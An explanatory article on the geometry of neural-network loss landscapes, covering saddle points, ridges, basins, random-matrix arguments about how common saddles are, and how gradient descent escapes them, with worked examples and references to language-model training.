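# Saddle points and ridges in the loss landscapes of pre-trained language models

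## What are basins, ridges and saddle points?

A neural network's loss landscape is a surface whose height at each point gives the network's error for one setting of its internal numbers. Training moves the network downhill on this surface. Basins are the hollows in the surface, and ridges are the raised ground between them. A saddle point is a level spot from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, like the top of a mountain pass. Researchers have asked whether the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, ends near the bottom of a basin, at a saddle point, or on a ridge between several basins. The answer matters for how fast training goes and how easily further training can change what a model does.

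### From text to a surface

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix those probabilities. To score one prediction, take the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute $-\ln p$. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one quarter costs 1.39, and certainty costs nothing. The next-token loss is the average of this cost over a body of text. With $\theta$ for the list of all parameters,

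$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(\text{token}_i \mid \text{the text before it}).$$

Pre-training starts from random parameters and lowers this loss on a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained parameters with a smaller, chosen data set, such as example answers to questions. Both stages move through the same parameter space, but the loss at each point, which is the height of the landscape, differs because the data and sometimes the loss formula are different.

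Even pre-training alone has more than one loss surface. Each training step uses only a batch of examples, and each batch has its own surface with its own slopes. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this batch loss from the population loss, which is the average over the whole data set. Below, "loss landscape" means the surface of the population loss unless stated otherwise.

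### Slope and curvature

The gradient, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the steepest uphill direction, and its length is the slope in that direction. Plain gradient descent repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step.

The Hessian, $H$, is a square table of the loss's second derivatives, which describe its curvature. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how fast the slope along parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ changes. For a smooth loss the table is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which is the curvature in that direction. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss bends upward, like a valley floor, and a negative eigenvalue, or "negative curvature",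 means that it bends downward. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to write out, but researchers can estimate its largest and smallest eigenvalues without doing so.

Slope and curvature together give a local approximation. For a small move $\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \delta^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

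According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), quadratic expansions of the loss predict the training of language models surprisingly well over short timescales. Over longer ones, they break down wherever there is negative curvature, because the quadratic formula then has the loss falling forever, while the true next-token loss can never go below zero. Cai and colleagues saw this mismatch throughout pre-training, where the quadratic version of the dynamics diverged while the real run stayed stable.

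### Critical points

A critical point is a parameter setting at which the gradient is zero. The signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues determine its type. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, and its index is the number of negative eigenvalues (some authors use the fraction instead). Physicists call the loss "energy", so a "high-energy" saddle is one whose loss is well above that of the minima.

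The standard example has two parameters:

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 - 3y^2).$$

The gradient of the loss is $(x, -3y)$, which vanishes only at the origin. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and −3, which are the curvatures along the $x$- and $y$-axes. The origin is therefore a saddle of index 1. The loss rises as you move away from it along the $x$-axis and falls along the $y$-axis, three times as steeply at the same distance.

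This function has the same Hessian everywhere, so the curvatures at the point (2, 1) are 1 and −3, as they are at the origin. But the gradient at (2, 1) is (2, −3), not zero, so (2, 1) is not a saddle point. Someone who measured only the eigenvalues could not tell the two points apart.

In real networks, many eigenvalues are zero or nearly so. When some are zero and the rest share a sign, the test is inconclusive. According to *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee* (2025), most critical points of over-parameterised networks, which have more parameters than the task requires, are highly degenerate in this way. Even tiny networks have this problem. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) maps the minima of networks that learn the exclusive-or function, but only for losses with an added penalty on every weight, because the connections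 between minima are well defined for those losses.

### Two basins and the pass between them

The function $f$ has no bottom, so it has no basins. Adding a constant and a term in $y^4$ supplies two:

$$g(x, y) = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 - 3y^2) + \tfrac{3}{4}y^4 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}(y^2-1)^2.$$

Near the origin, $g$ is the earlier saddle raised by ¾. Further out, the loss reaches zero at two minima, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The line $y = 0$ between them is a ridge, because the loss falls as you step off it to either side.

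| Point | Height | Gradient | Curvatures | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 and 6 | a minimum |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.42 | (0, −1.125) | 1 and −0.75 | a hillside within one basin |
| (2, 0) | 2.75 | (2, 0) | 1 and −3 | a sloping point on the ridge |
| (0, 0) | 0.75 | (0, 0) | 1 and −3 | a saddle of index 1 |

Three of these four points have negative curvature, two of the three lie on the ridge, and only one is a saddle point.

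"Basin" has two very different meanings in the literature. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, take the term from physical chemistry, where a basin of attraction is the set of all points from which steepest descent leads to the same minimum. In the example, everything with $y > 0$ belongs to the basin of (0, 1), including points with very high loss. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for a much smaller region around a trained model, within which performance hardly changes and outside which the model rapidly loses its abilities. On that account, pre-training creates a "basic capability basin" in which the model has a general command of language. The sharp edge appears mainly in benchmarks that score the text a model generates, while the surface stays smooth in benchmarks that use the probabilities the model assigns. A model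 can therefore leave a capability basin without crossing a ridge in the loss.

A barrier is the rise in loss that a given path between two parameter settings must cross. The usual path is the straight line. For two models $A$ and $B$ of about equal loss, *BUMP* (2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to work by Frankle and colleagues in 2020:

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-t)\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

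The barrier between the two minima of $g$ is ¾. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives a formula that estimates the barrier from the two ends alone when two networks have branched off from a common ancestor. If both ends have curvature $h$ along the line and lie a distance $d$ apart, the formula reduces to $hd^2/8$ at the midpoint, plus an error that grows with the cube of the distance. That error can be large, and for $g$ the estimate is 6 × 4 / 8 = 3, four times the true barrier.

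A ridge separates two networks only if every path between them climbs, so a tall barrier on the straight line does not prove that a ridge exists. The best-known evidence that there is often a path around such a barrier is *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), a study of image classifiers. It reports curved paths between separately trained networks on which the loss barely rises above that of the networks themselves. The training runs reached a loss below the average peak of these paths only somewhere between half and four fifths of the way through.

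Where every path must climb, the lowest crossing is a saddle of index 1. The argument is short. Of all routes between two minima, take the one whose highest point is lowest. If the ground at that point still sloped, one could shift the route slightly downhill there and lower its top, so the gradient must be zero. The route falls away in front and behind, which gives one downward direction. If there were a second, independent one, a walker could skirt the top at a lower level, as one walks round a hill instead of over it. That leaves exactly one. (The argument assumes that no eigenvalue is zero. The mountain pass theorem proves that a critical point exists at the height of the lowest crossing, under certain conditions on the function.)

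Away from the saddle point, the ridge generally slopes along its crest. At (2, 0) in the example, the loss falls to both sides and also along the crest towards the saddle point. The crest may also be level at higher saddle points and local maxima. In a model with $N$ parameters, the boundary between two basins of attraction has $N-1$ dimensions, and saddle points make up comparatively little of it.

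Chemists have used this picture for decades. Their standard test case, the Müller-Brown surface, has minima that represent the starting and finished molecules of a reaction, joined by an index-1 saddle called the transition state. Ballard and colleagues applied the same search tools to very small neural networks trained to predict which of four stable arrangements a cluster of three atoms would settle into. They found 162 minima and 1,504 transition states with three hidden units, and 19,045 minima and 34,052 transition states with six. A language model is far too large for such a count, so claims about its ridges are based on local measurements and particular paths.

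### What a claim about a saddle has to name

A saddle point must have a zero gradient as well as a negative eigenvalue, and a zero gradient cannot be assumed for language models. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a language model of 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens and found that the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end.

That result does not by itself show that the population loss was still sloping. A batch gradient is the population gradient plus sampling noise, and Defazio points out that in language-model training, the noise and the scaling effect of certain layers mostly determine its length. He attributes the late rise in length to an interaction between those layers, the learning-rate schedule and weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights. So a long batch gradient cannot rule out that a model sits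 at a critical point, nor can a flat loss curve confirm it. Testing the claim requires averaging the gradient over enough data for the noise to cancel.

Whether a point is stationary also depends on which loss is being measured. Suppose that pre-training on $g$ has ended exactly at its minimum (0, 1), and that a new task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$. The gradient of the new loss at that point is (−1, 0), so the same parameters are stationary for $g$ but lie on a slope of the new loss. This is normal in fine-tuning, and useful, because gradient descent could not move the parameters if the new gradient were zero. A claim that a model is at a saddle point therefore needs to specify the loss, the data and the parameter setting.

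### Why pictures of the landscape mislead

Most published pictures of loss landscapes are slices. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) describe the usual method, which is to take a trained network $\theta^*$, choose two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$ (here $\eta$ is not the learning rate), and plot $\mathcal{L}(\theta^* + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$ for a range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They caution that a bowl-shaped slice shows only that positive curvatures dominate, because the curvature along a random direction combines all the eigenvalues.

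The mixing can hide a saddle almost completely. In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) built an artificial saddle with 1,000 upward directions and hundreds of downward ones, all equally curved, and cut 10,000 random two-dimensional slices through it. Only about 0.5% of the slices looked like a saddle. They then examined ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 parameters, at the end of training. The curvature of its loss ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9, yet random slices seemed to show a minimum. In a larger classifier, DenseNet-121, following the direction of most negative curvature reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the end of training. The same move gave a large loss on test images, so following a hidden downward direction does not always improve the model.

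The shape a slice shows depends on the directions chosen for it. In *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Li and Zhan (2024) also studied image networks. They found that slices along random directions nearly always showed a simple valley with the network at the bottom, while slices that paired an eigenvector of positive curvature with one of negative curvature showed saddle shapes. Random directions also miss ordinary slopes, because in the paper's measurements they were within about a quarter of a degree of perpendicular to the downhill direction.

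A chosen slice can also show a saddle point where the full loss has none. Suppose the worked example has a third parameter $z$, so that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2-3y^2)+z$. Every slice at constant $z$ has a saddle point at $x = y = 0$, but the full loss has no critical point because it slopes along $z$ everywhere.

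## Why would saddle points be common, and what makes one high-energy?

Suppose we set the sign of each of the $n$ Hessian eigenvalues at a critical point by flipping a fair coin. A minimum needs all of them to be positive, so the point would be a minimum with probability $2^{-n}$. With one parameter, half of all critical points would be minima and the rest maxima. With two parameters, half would be saddles, and with 20, only about one in a million would be a minimum.

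Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues applied a refined version of this argument to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). They argued that saddle points make large networks hard to train. Many researchers at the time blamed poor local minima instead.

### Eigenvalues repel each other

The coin-flip figure is far too high because the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent. The simplest random model of a Hessian is a symmetric matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero, where the diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others. The diagonal entries are the curvatures along the parameter axes, so they must all be positive at a minimum, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The other entries must also be small enough that the loss does not curve downward in any other direction. With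 two parameters, this second condition cuts the probability from 0.25 to $(2-\sqrt2)/4$, or 0.146. With three, it cuts the probability from 0.125 to 0.025.

For large $n$, Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived the rate of decline:

$$P(\text{all eigenvalues positive}) \sim \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ln 3}{4}\,n^2\right), \qquad \frac{\ln 3}{4} \approx 0.2747.$$

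At $n = 20$ this leading term is about $10^{-48}$. The square comes from the joint probability density of the eigenvalues, which is proportional to

$$\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i^2\Big).$$

The product is close to zero whenever two eigenvalues nearly coincide, so the eigenvalues behave like charged particles on a line, which repel each other while a spring pulls each one towards zero. Left alone, they spread out in a semicircular distribution, half on each side of zero. Forcing them all to be positive squeezes every pair, and the number of pairs grows as $n^2$.

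The same stiffness keeps the number of negative eigenvalues very close to $n/2$. According to *How many eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix are positive?* (2010), the variance of this number grows only as $\ln n/\pi^2$. For a million eigenvalues, that leading term gives a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with 500 if independent coin flips decided the signs.

### Height and index in a random landscape

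The $n^2$ law describes matrices without reference to a surface. Minima on a random surface are much less rare than the law implies, for a reason that also explains why higher critical points tend to have a higher index.

In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) studied Gaussian random fields, which are random surfaces whose heights at any set of points are jointly normal. At each point of such a surface, the diagonal entries of the Hessian share a random part. Changing that part moves the whole semicircle of eigenvalues left or right without squeezing it, so large shifts are far more likely than in a random matrix without this shared part. The semicircle tends to lie further left at higher points, so they tend to have fewer positive curvatures.

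From Bray and Dean's formulas, minima make up roughly $e^{-n}$ of all critical points. That is two in a billion for $n = 20$, which is rarer than coin flips would give but enormously more common than $10^{-48}$. (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, a forerunner of the Dauphin paper, give the $e^{-n}$ rate for an unconstrained random matrix, where it does not hold.)

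The formulas also give the typical index at each height. In the table, 0 is the average height of the surface and −1 is the threshold below which the whole semicircle lies to the right of zero.

| Height of the critical point | Typical share of negative curvatures |
|---|---|
| −1 or lower | 0%, a minimum |
| −0.9 | 2% |
| −0.5 | 20% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 or higher | 100%, a maximum |

Just above the threshold, the index grows as the 3/2 power of the extra height. Pennington and Bahri obtained the same exponent for a simplified model of network losses in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (2017), and their simulations supported it.

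A high-energy saddle is defined only by its height above the minima. In a random landscape, such a saddle almost certainly also has a large share of downward directions, but this may not hold in other landscapes. When the phrase is used more loosely, as in work on retraining the language model GPT-2 on images, it doesn't necessarily imply a large share of downward directions either.

The great majority of saddles have higher loss than the lowest passes between basins, and many more directions of descent. Such a pass has index 1, meaning one negative curvature, which is a vanishing share when there are many parameters. In the more general random model of *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022), critical points with a vanishing share of negative curvatures do not exponentially outnumber minima.

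Dauphin and colleagues also concluded from this theory that no local minimum is likely to be much worse than the global one. This is a stronger claim than Bray and Dean's result, in which most minima lie in a narrow range of heights, at or somewhat above the threshold. The position of that range does not depend on the size of the region searched, but the deepest minimum gets deeper as the region grows. In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) proved that the expected number of critical points also depends on how fast the region's volume grows with the number of dimensions. That number may fall toward zero, critical points may switch from rare to abundant at one level whatever their index, or they may form layers sorted by index and level.

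### From magnets to networks

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) applies these results to networks using the spherical spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions. The paper starts with a classifier built from rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. The classifier's output is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along the way, if every unit on the path is active.

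Several simplifications then turn this sum into a spin glass. The inputs on different paths become independent random numbers, although in a real network all paths from one pixel carry the same value. Every path is switched on with the same probability, independently of the input. The network has only $\Lambda$ distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections, and the sum of their squares is fixed. Up to constants, the loss of a network with $H$ layers of weights becomes

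$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},$$

where the $X$ are independent normal random numbers.

Mathematicians had already worked out the critical points of this function. For large $\Lambda$, those above the height $-2\Lambda\sqrt{(H-1)/H}$ are overwhelmingly likely to have a high index. Those below it lie in layers within a very thin band. The lowest layer contains only minima, the next also has saddles of index 1, the one above that adds index 2, and so on. Throughout the band, minima exponentially outnumber saddles of any given index. For $H = 3$, the formulas give a threshold of −1.633 per weight and a lowest point of −1.657. The average height is zero, so all the minima lie in the bottom 1.5% of the range between the lowest point and the average.

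The paper's experiments are consistent with this picture but test little of it. They used small one-hidden-layer networks trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set). The final test losses clustered more tightly for larger networks, but the theory describes the training loss. At the end of training, at most on the order of 1% of the curvatures were negative. The model also predicts that the climb from a typical low minimum to the deepest one grows with the size of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the curved, almost level paths that *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* reported between separately trained image classifiers.

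The simplifications are the weak point. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) called them "possibly unrealistic" in *Open Problem* and asked whether some could be dropped. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* drops some of them and proves that every local minimum of a deep non-linear network is a global one and that all other critical points are saddles. However, its proof still needs an independence assumption of the same kind. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) still describes several of the original assumptions as undesirable.

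### Looking for critical points in small networks

Dauphin and colleagues tested the predicted relation between index and error on networks small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They shrank the images in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to 10 × 10 pixels. They found critical points with Newton's method, which jumps to the point where the local quadratic approximation has zero gradient, whether that is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. For the earlier example $f(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2-3y^2)$, one Newton step from (2, 1) lands exactly on the saddle at the origin.

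The MNIST experiment used 200 searches. Half started near parameters that networks trained with the saddle-free Newton optimiser had reached during their first 20 passes over the data, and half started at random weights. The CIFAR-10 searches started from points that 100 networks passed through during training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

The points they found lay along a rising curve, with a larger share of negative curvatures at higher error. The eigenvalues shifted left as the error rose, as Bray and Dean's theory predicts. However, their distribution had a large spike at zero and was not a semicircle.

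Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) argue in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* that most of these points were probably not critical points. Newton's method uses curvature to estimate how far away the gradient reaches zero. Where the gradient points along directions of zero curvature, the method can't make that estimate and can get stuck on a slope. They call such places gradient-flat. One of their test functions varies with $x$ as $\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x$. Its only critical point is at $x=-3$, but some searches ended at $x=\sqrt2$, where the curvature is zero and the slope is still about 3.3.

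A version of Newton's method was first tested on a linear network, whose true critical points are known from theory. The search recovered the correct relation between index and loss when the limit on the remaining gradient was strict enough, but got it badly wrong when the limit was loose. In 100 searches on a small non-linear network that learns to reproduce images of digits, only 14% ended at likely critical points. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest reached neither.

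When Frye and colleagues plotted index against loss at the flattest places along these searches, the rising curve still appeared. The few likely critical points did not follow it, because their index was low even though their loss was that of a network with every parameter set to zero. Dauphin and colleagues gave no gradient limit for their search, so we can't tell from the paper how many of their points were critical. Their curve is still decent evidence that negative curvature becomes less common as the loss falls, at least in small networks and at places with a small gradient, but it is weak evidence about saddle points.

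### Saddles that come from symmetry

We can show that some saddles exist by constructing them, without a statistical argument. Suppose a network is at a critical point and one of its hidden units contributes $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the output, where $x$ is the unit's input and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. We can replace this unit with two copies that have the same input weights $w$ and output weights $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$. Their contributions add up to the original one, so the loss stays the same for every $\gamma$.

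The gradient stays at zero too. The slope along each copy's output weight equals the original slope, and the slope along its input weights is the original slope times $\gamma$ or $1-\gamma$. The original slopes were zero, so these are also zero. One critical point of the smaller network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, all with the same loss. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, credit this result to Fukumizu and Amari.

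To see whether the line consists of saddles, pull the two copies apart. Move the input weights of one by $(1-\gamma)\delta$ and those of the other by $-\gamma\delta$. To second order, the loss changes by

$$\tfrac12\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\,\delta^\top M\,\delta,$$

where $M$ is a matrix that depends on the data and on the network's remaining errors. If $M$ has eigenvalues of both signs, some choice of $\delta$ lowers the loss, and the line is made of saddles. Part of the line can be a set of minima only if all the eigenvalues of $M$ have the same sign. In tiny networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), Martinelli and colleagues found that 10% to 30% of training runs settled on such stable stretches. Adding bias terms removed almost all of them.

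Duplicating units usually turns a poor minimum of a small network into saddles of a larger one, which may partly explain why a few extra units make training easier. How common these saddles are depends on width. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), the families of critical points that symmetry creates far outnumber the families of global minima when a network is slightly wider than its task requires, but the reverse is true in very wide networks.

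These saddles can be high-energy, since each has the same loss as a smaller and possibly much worse network. Duplicating a unit adds at most one downward direction for each of its input weights, however high the loss is. A critical point with high loss therefore need not have a large share of negative curvatures, so the random-landscape table cannot be used here to infer a saddle's index from its loss.

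A language model with only two parameters already has a high-energy saddle. Take a text made of two tokens in which the next token differs from the current one 90% of the time. Let the model multiply an input weight $u$ by an output weight $v$ and predict a change with probability $1/(1+e^{-uv})$. Its next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v)=0.9\ln(1+e^{-uv})+0.1\ln(1+e^{uv}).$$

Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the predictions unchanged, so the gradient must be zero at the origin. The curvatures there are 0.4 and −0.4, which makes the origin a saddle. Its loss is 0.69, the same as guessing at random. The only other critical points are minima, which form two curves along which $uv=\ln 9$. Unlike a random landscape, this one has no maxima, and its connected minima all have the same loss, 0.33.

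### What survives for language models

The duplication argument applies directly to the layers of hidden units in transformers, the networks behind current language models. If a narrower transformer has a critical point of the next-token loss, a wider one has lines of critical points with the same loss, as long as the loss includes no penalty on the weights. Stable stretches on these lines should be rare, because theoretical work that Martinelli and colleagues cite predicts few of them in networks with several layers or several outputs. It is therefore reasonable to expect high-energy saddles in the loss landscapes of large language models, though the argument does not show whether training ever goes near them.

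The exact relation between height and index on a Gaussian surface does not carry over to language models. The next-token loss is never negative, and it never bends downward along the output layer's weights if the model does not also use them to represent its input tokens. The share of negative curvatures therefore cannot reach 100% however high the loss is, whereas on a Gaussian surface it does. Another difference is the spike of near-zero eigenvalues, which makes the index depend on how small an eigenvalue must be to count as zero. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compares random matrices with the Hessians of trained networks and gets good matches from less standard families rather than the usual ones. Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be even more common in larger networks, which would make finding the critical points of a language model harder still.

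The looser claim, that negative curvature becomes less common as the loss falls, is more plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Dauphin and colleagues' closest experiment to a modern language model used a recurrent network with 120 hidden units that predicted text one character at a time. When its training stalled, they switched to the saddle-free Newton method. The error dropped, and the new solution had fewer negative eigenvalues. This compares only two solutions of one small network, and neither was shown to be a critical point.

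Even if almost all critical points of a language model's loss are saddles, a trained model isn't necessarily likely to be at one, because training follows the slope downhill rather than picking critical points at random. Frye and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent almost never converges to an ordinary saddle, one with a clearly negative curvature. The relation between height and index, to the extent that it holds, is also evidence against pre-training ending at a high-energy saddle. A well-trained model has a low pre-training loss, so the theory predicts few downward directions for it. The model could still start high up on the loss of a new task, where the same parameters may perform badly.

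## How do saddle points slow training, and how does an optimiser leave them?

Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope. Near a saddle point the slope is close to zero, so the steps are tiny and the loss may hardly change for a long time. The slope grows as the parameters move away, and for a quadratic loss we can calculate exactly how long the escape takes.

### The escape rate

Suppose the parameters lie at a distance $v$ from a saddle point, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The slope in that direction is $\lambda v$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

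$$v \leftarrow v-\eta\lambda v=(1-\eta\lambda)\,v.$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, the distance shrinks, provided that the learning rate is below $2/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is negative, the distance grows by a factor of $1+\eta|\lambda|$ at every step. Going from a distance $r_0$ to a distance $r$ then takes

$$t=\frac{\ln(r/r_0)}{\ln(1+\eta|\lambda|)}\approx\frac{\ln(r/r_0)}{\eta|\lambda|}\ \text{steps}.$$

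The saddle of $f(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2-3y^2)$ has $\lambda=-3$ along the $y$-axis. With $\eta=0.01$, the distance from the saddle along this axis grows by 3% per step, so going from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 156 steps. Starting a thousand times closer, at 0.000001, increases this to only about 390 steps. With curvature a hundred times weaker, at −0.03, going from 0.001 to 0.1 would take about 15,350 steps. The strength of the negative curvature therefore matters much more than the starting distance, which affects the number of steps only through its logarithm.

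The loss barely changes during most of the escape. In the 156-step example, 99% of the fall comes in the second half, so a loss curve would show a plateau followed by a drop.

The exponential growth ends when the curvature changes. In the two-basin example $g$, the curvature along $y$ is $9y^2-3$. It turns positive at a distance of 0.58 from the saddle, and the run then settles at the minimum at $y=1$ or $y=-1$. Cai and colleagues point out that in a purely quadratic loss, lowering the learning rate slows the growth but never stops it. They call the resulting mismatch with real training the edge of convexity.

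### Almost every start leads away

A run on $g$ that starts exactly on the ridge line $y=0$ slides along the crest to the saddle point and stays there. With small enough steps, a run that starts anywhere else nearby ends at one of the two minima. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that such bad starts are always vanishingly rare if the saddle is strict, meaning that its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Their theorem assumes that

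- the loss is twice continuously differentiable,
- no curvature anywhere in the landscape exceeds some number $L$ in size,
- the learning rate is constant and below $1/L$, and
- the starting point is random, drawn from a distribution with a density.

Gradient descent then converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. Close to the saddle, the points that lead to it form a surface with fewer dimensions than the landscape, like the ridge line in the plane, so the surface has no volume. The limit on the learning rate makes each step reversible, so the set of starting points that reach this surface has no volume either.

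The theorem covers a single saddle or a countable set of them, so it does not cover the lines of saddles that duplicated hidden units create, which are uncountable. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* proves that a 2025 method, which finds its step length by trial and error, avoids all strict saddles at once. *Heavy-ball dynamics with Hessian-driven damping for non-convex optimization under the Łojasiewicz condition* (2025) proves a similar result for a form of momentum, provided the run converges.

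In real training, the learning rate also changes. According to *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026), gradient descent still avoids strict saddles if the learning rates add up to infinity. The condition matters because the distance from the saddle grows over a whole run by a factor of about $e^{|\lambda|\sum\eta}$, which is finite if the sum is finite.

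### Escape can take exponentially long

Gradient descent may eventually escape a saddle but take too long for this to be useful. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a smooth loss with $d$ parameters on which gradient descent has to pass $d$ saddles in turn. Near the first saddle, the loss in two of the parameters is $-ax_1^2+bx_2^2$, so $x_1$ grows while $x_2$ shrinks. However, gradient descent has to escape the second saddle along $x_2$. The longer the first escape takes, the more $x_2$ shrinks and the closer the run comes to the second saddle's ridge line.

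Here the logarithm no longer keeps the escape short. If the first escape takes $t_1$ steps, $x_2$ shrinks exponentially in $t_1$, so its logarithm grows in magnitude in proportion to $t_1$. This adds about $(b/a)\,t_1$ steps to the second escape. The run therefore leaves each saddle at least $1+b/a$ times as late as the one before. With the values in the proof this factor is 3.7, so the run leaves the tenth saddle more than 100,000 times as late as the first.

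This happens from ordinary random starts, such as a uniform draw from a cube. But the construction is rather special, because the saddles are lined up so that each escape makes the next one harder, and all the minima lie outside the region of random starts. Du and colleagues left open whether the same delay occurs when a minimum lies inside that region. The delay doesn't require a long row of saddles. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a case with only two parameters.

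### Small random kicks fix this

Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, added a rule to gradient descent that moves the parameters to a random point in a tiny ball around their current position if the slope is small and there has been no such move recently.

A random kick works because gradient descent gets stuck only from a thin band of points near the saddle, and the kick is very unlikely to land there. The band is thin because when two points differ only along the most negative eigenvector, the gap between them grows by a factor of $1+\eta|\lambda|$ at each step, so they can't both stay near the saddle. On the loss that Du and colleagues built, gradient descent with random kicks takes about the same time to escape each saddle.

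For a loss whose curvature has bounded size and changes at a rate of at most $\rho$, the kicked version reaches a point with

$$\|\nabla\mathcal L\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\min}(H)\ge-\sqrt{\rho\,\epsilon}$$

in a number of steps that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and as the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, the fourth power of the logarithm is about 184,000. That is hardly negligible, but it is far less than a billion.

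The end condition allows some negative curvature to remain, so a run can meet it without reaching a minimum. With $\rho=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian can be as low as −0.1.

Two of the assumptions fit neural networks poorly. The first is the bound on curvature, which fails even for $g$, because the curvature of its $y^4$ term grows without limit. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) proves efficient escape under a weaker condition. The second is access to exact gradients. According to *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), the number of steps with batch gradients and added kicks grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, multiplied by the number of parameters if the batch gradients can change abruptly from point to point.

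### Degenerate saddles

None of these guarantees covers a saddle with no negative eigenvalue. Such a non-strict saddle is always degenerate, meaning that its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, and the way down shows only in third or higher derivatives. (A degenerate saddle that also has a negative eigenvalue is still strict, so the theorem of Lee and colleagues applies to it. Jin and colleagues use "strict" and "non-degenerate" as synonyms, which can be confusing.)

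The simplest case is the function $x^3$, which has zero slope and zero curvature at $x=0$. Gradient descent from a small positive $x$ creeps towards 0 but never passes it. These starting points fill a whole interval, so a random start can easily land on one. Starts on the negative side do escape, but slowly. With $\eta=0.01$, going from −0.001 to −0.1 takes about 33,000 steps, compared with 156 in the earlier example. The escape time now grows as $1/r_0$ instead of logarithmically, so starting a thousand times closer makes the escape take about a thousand times longer.

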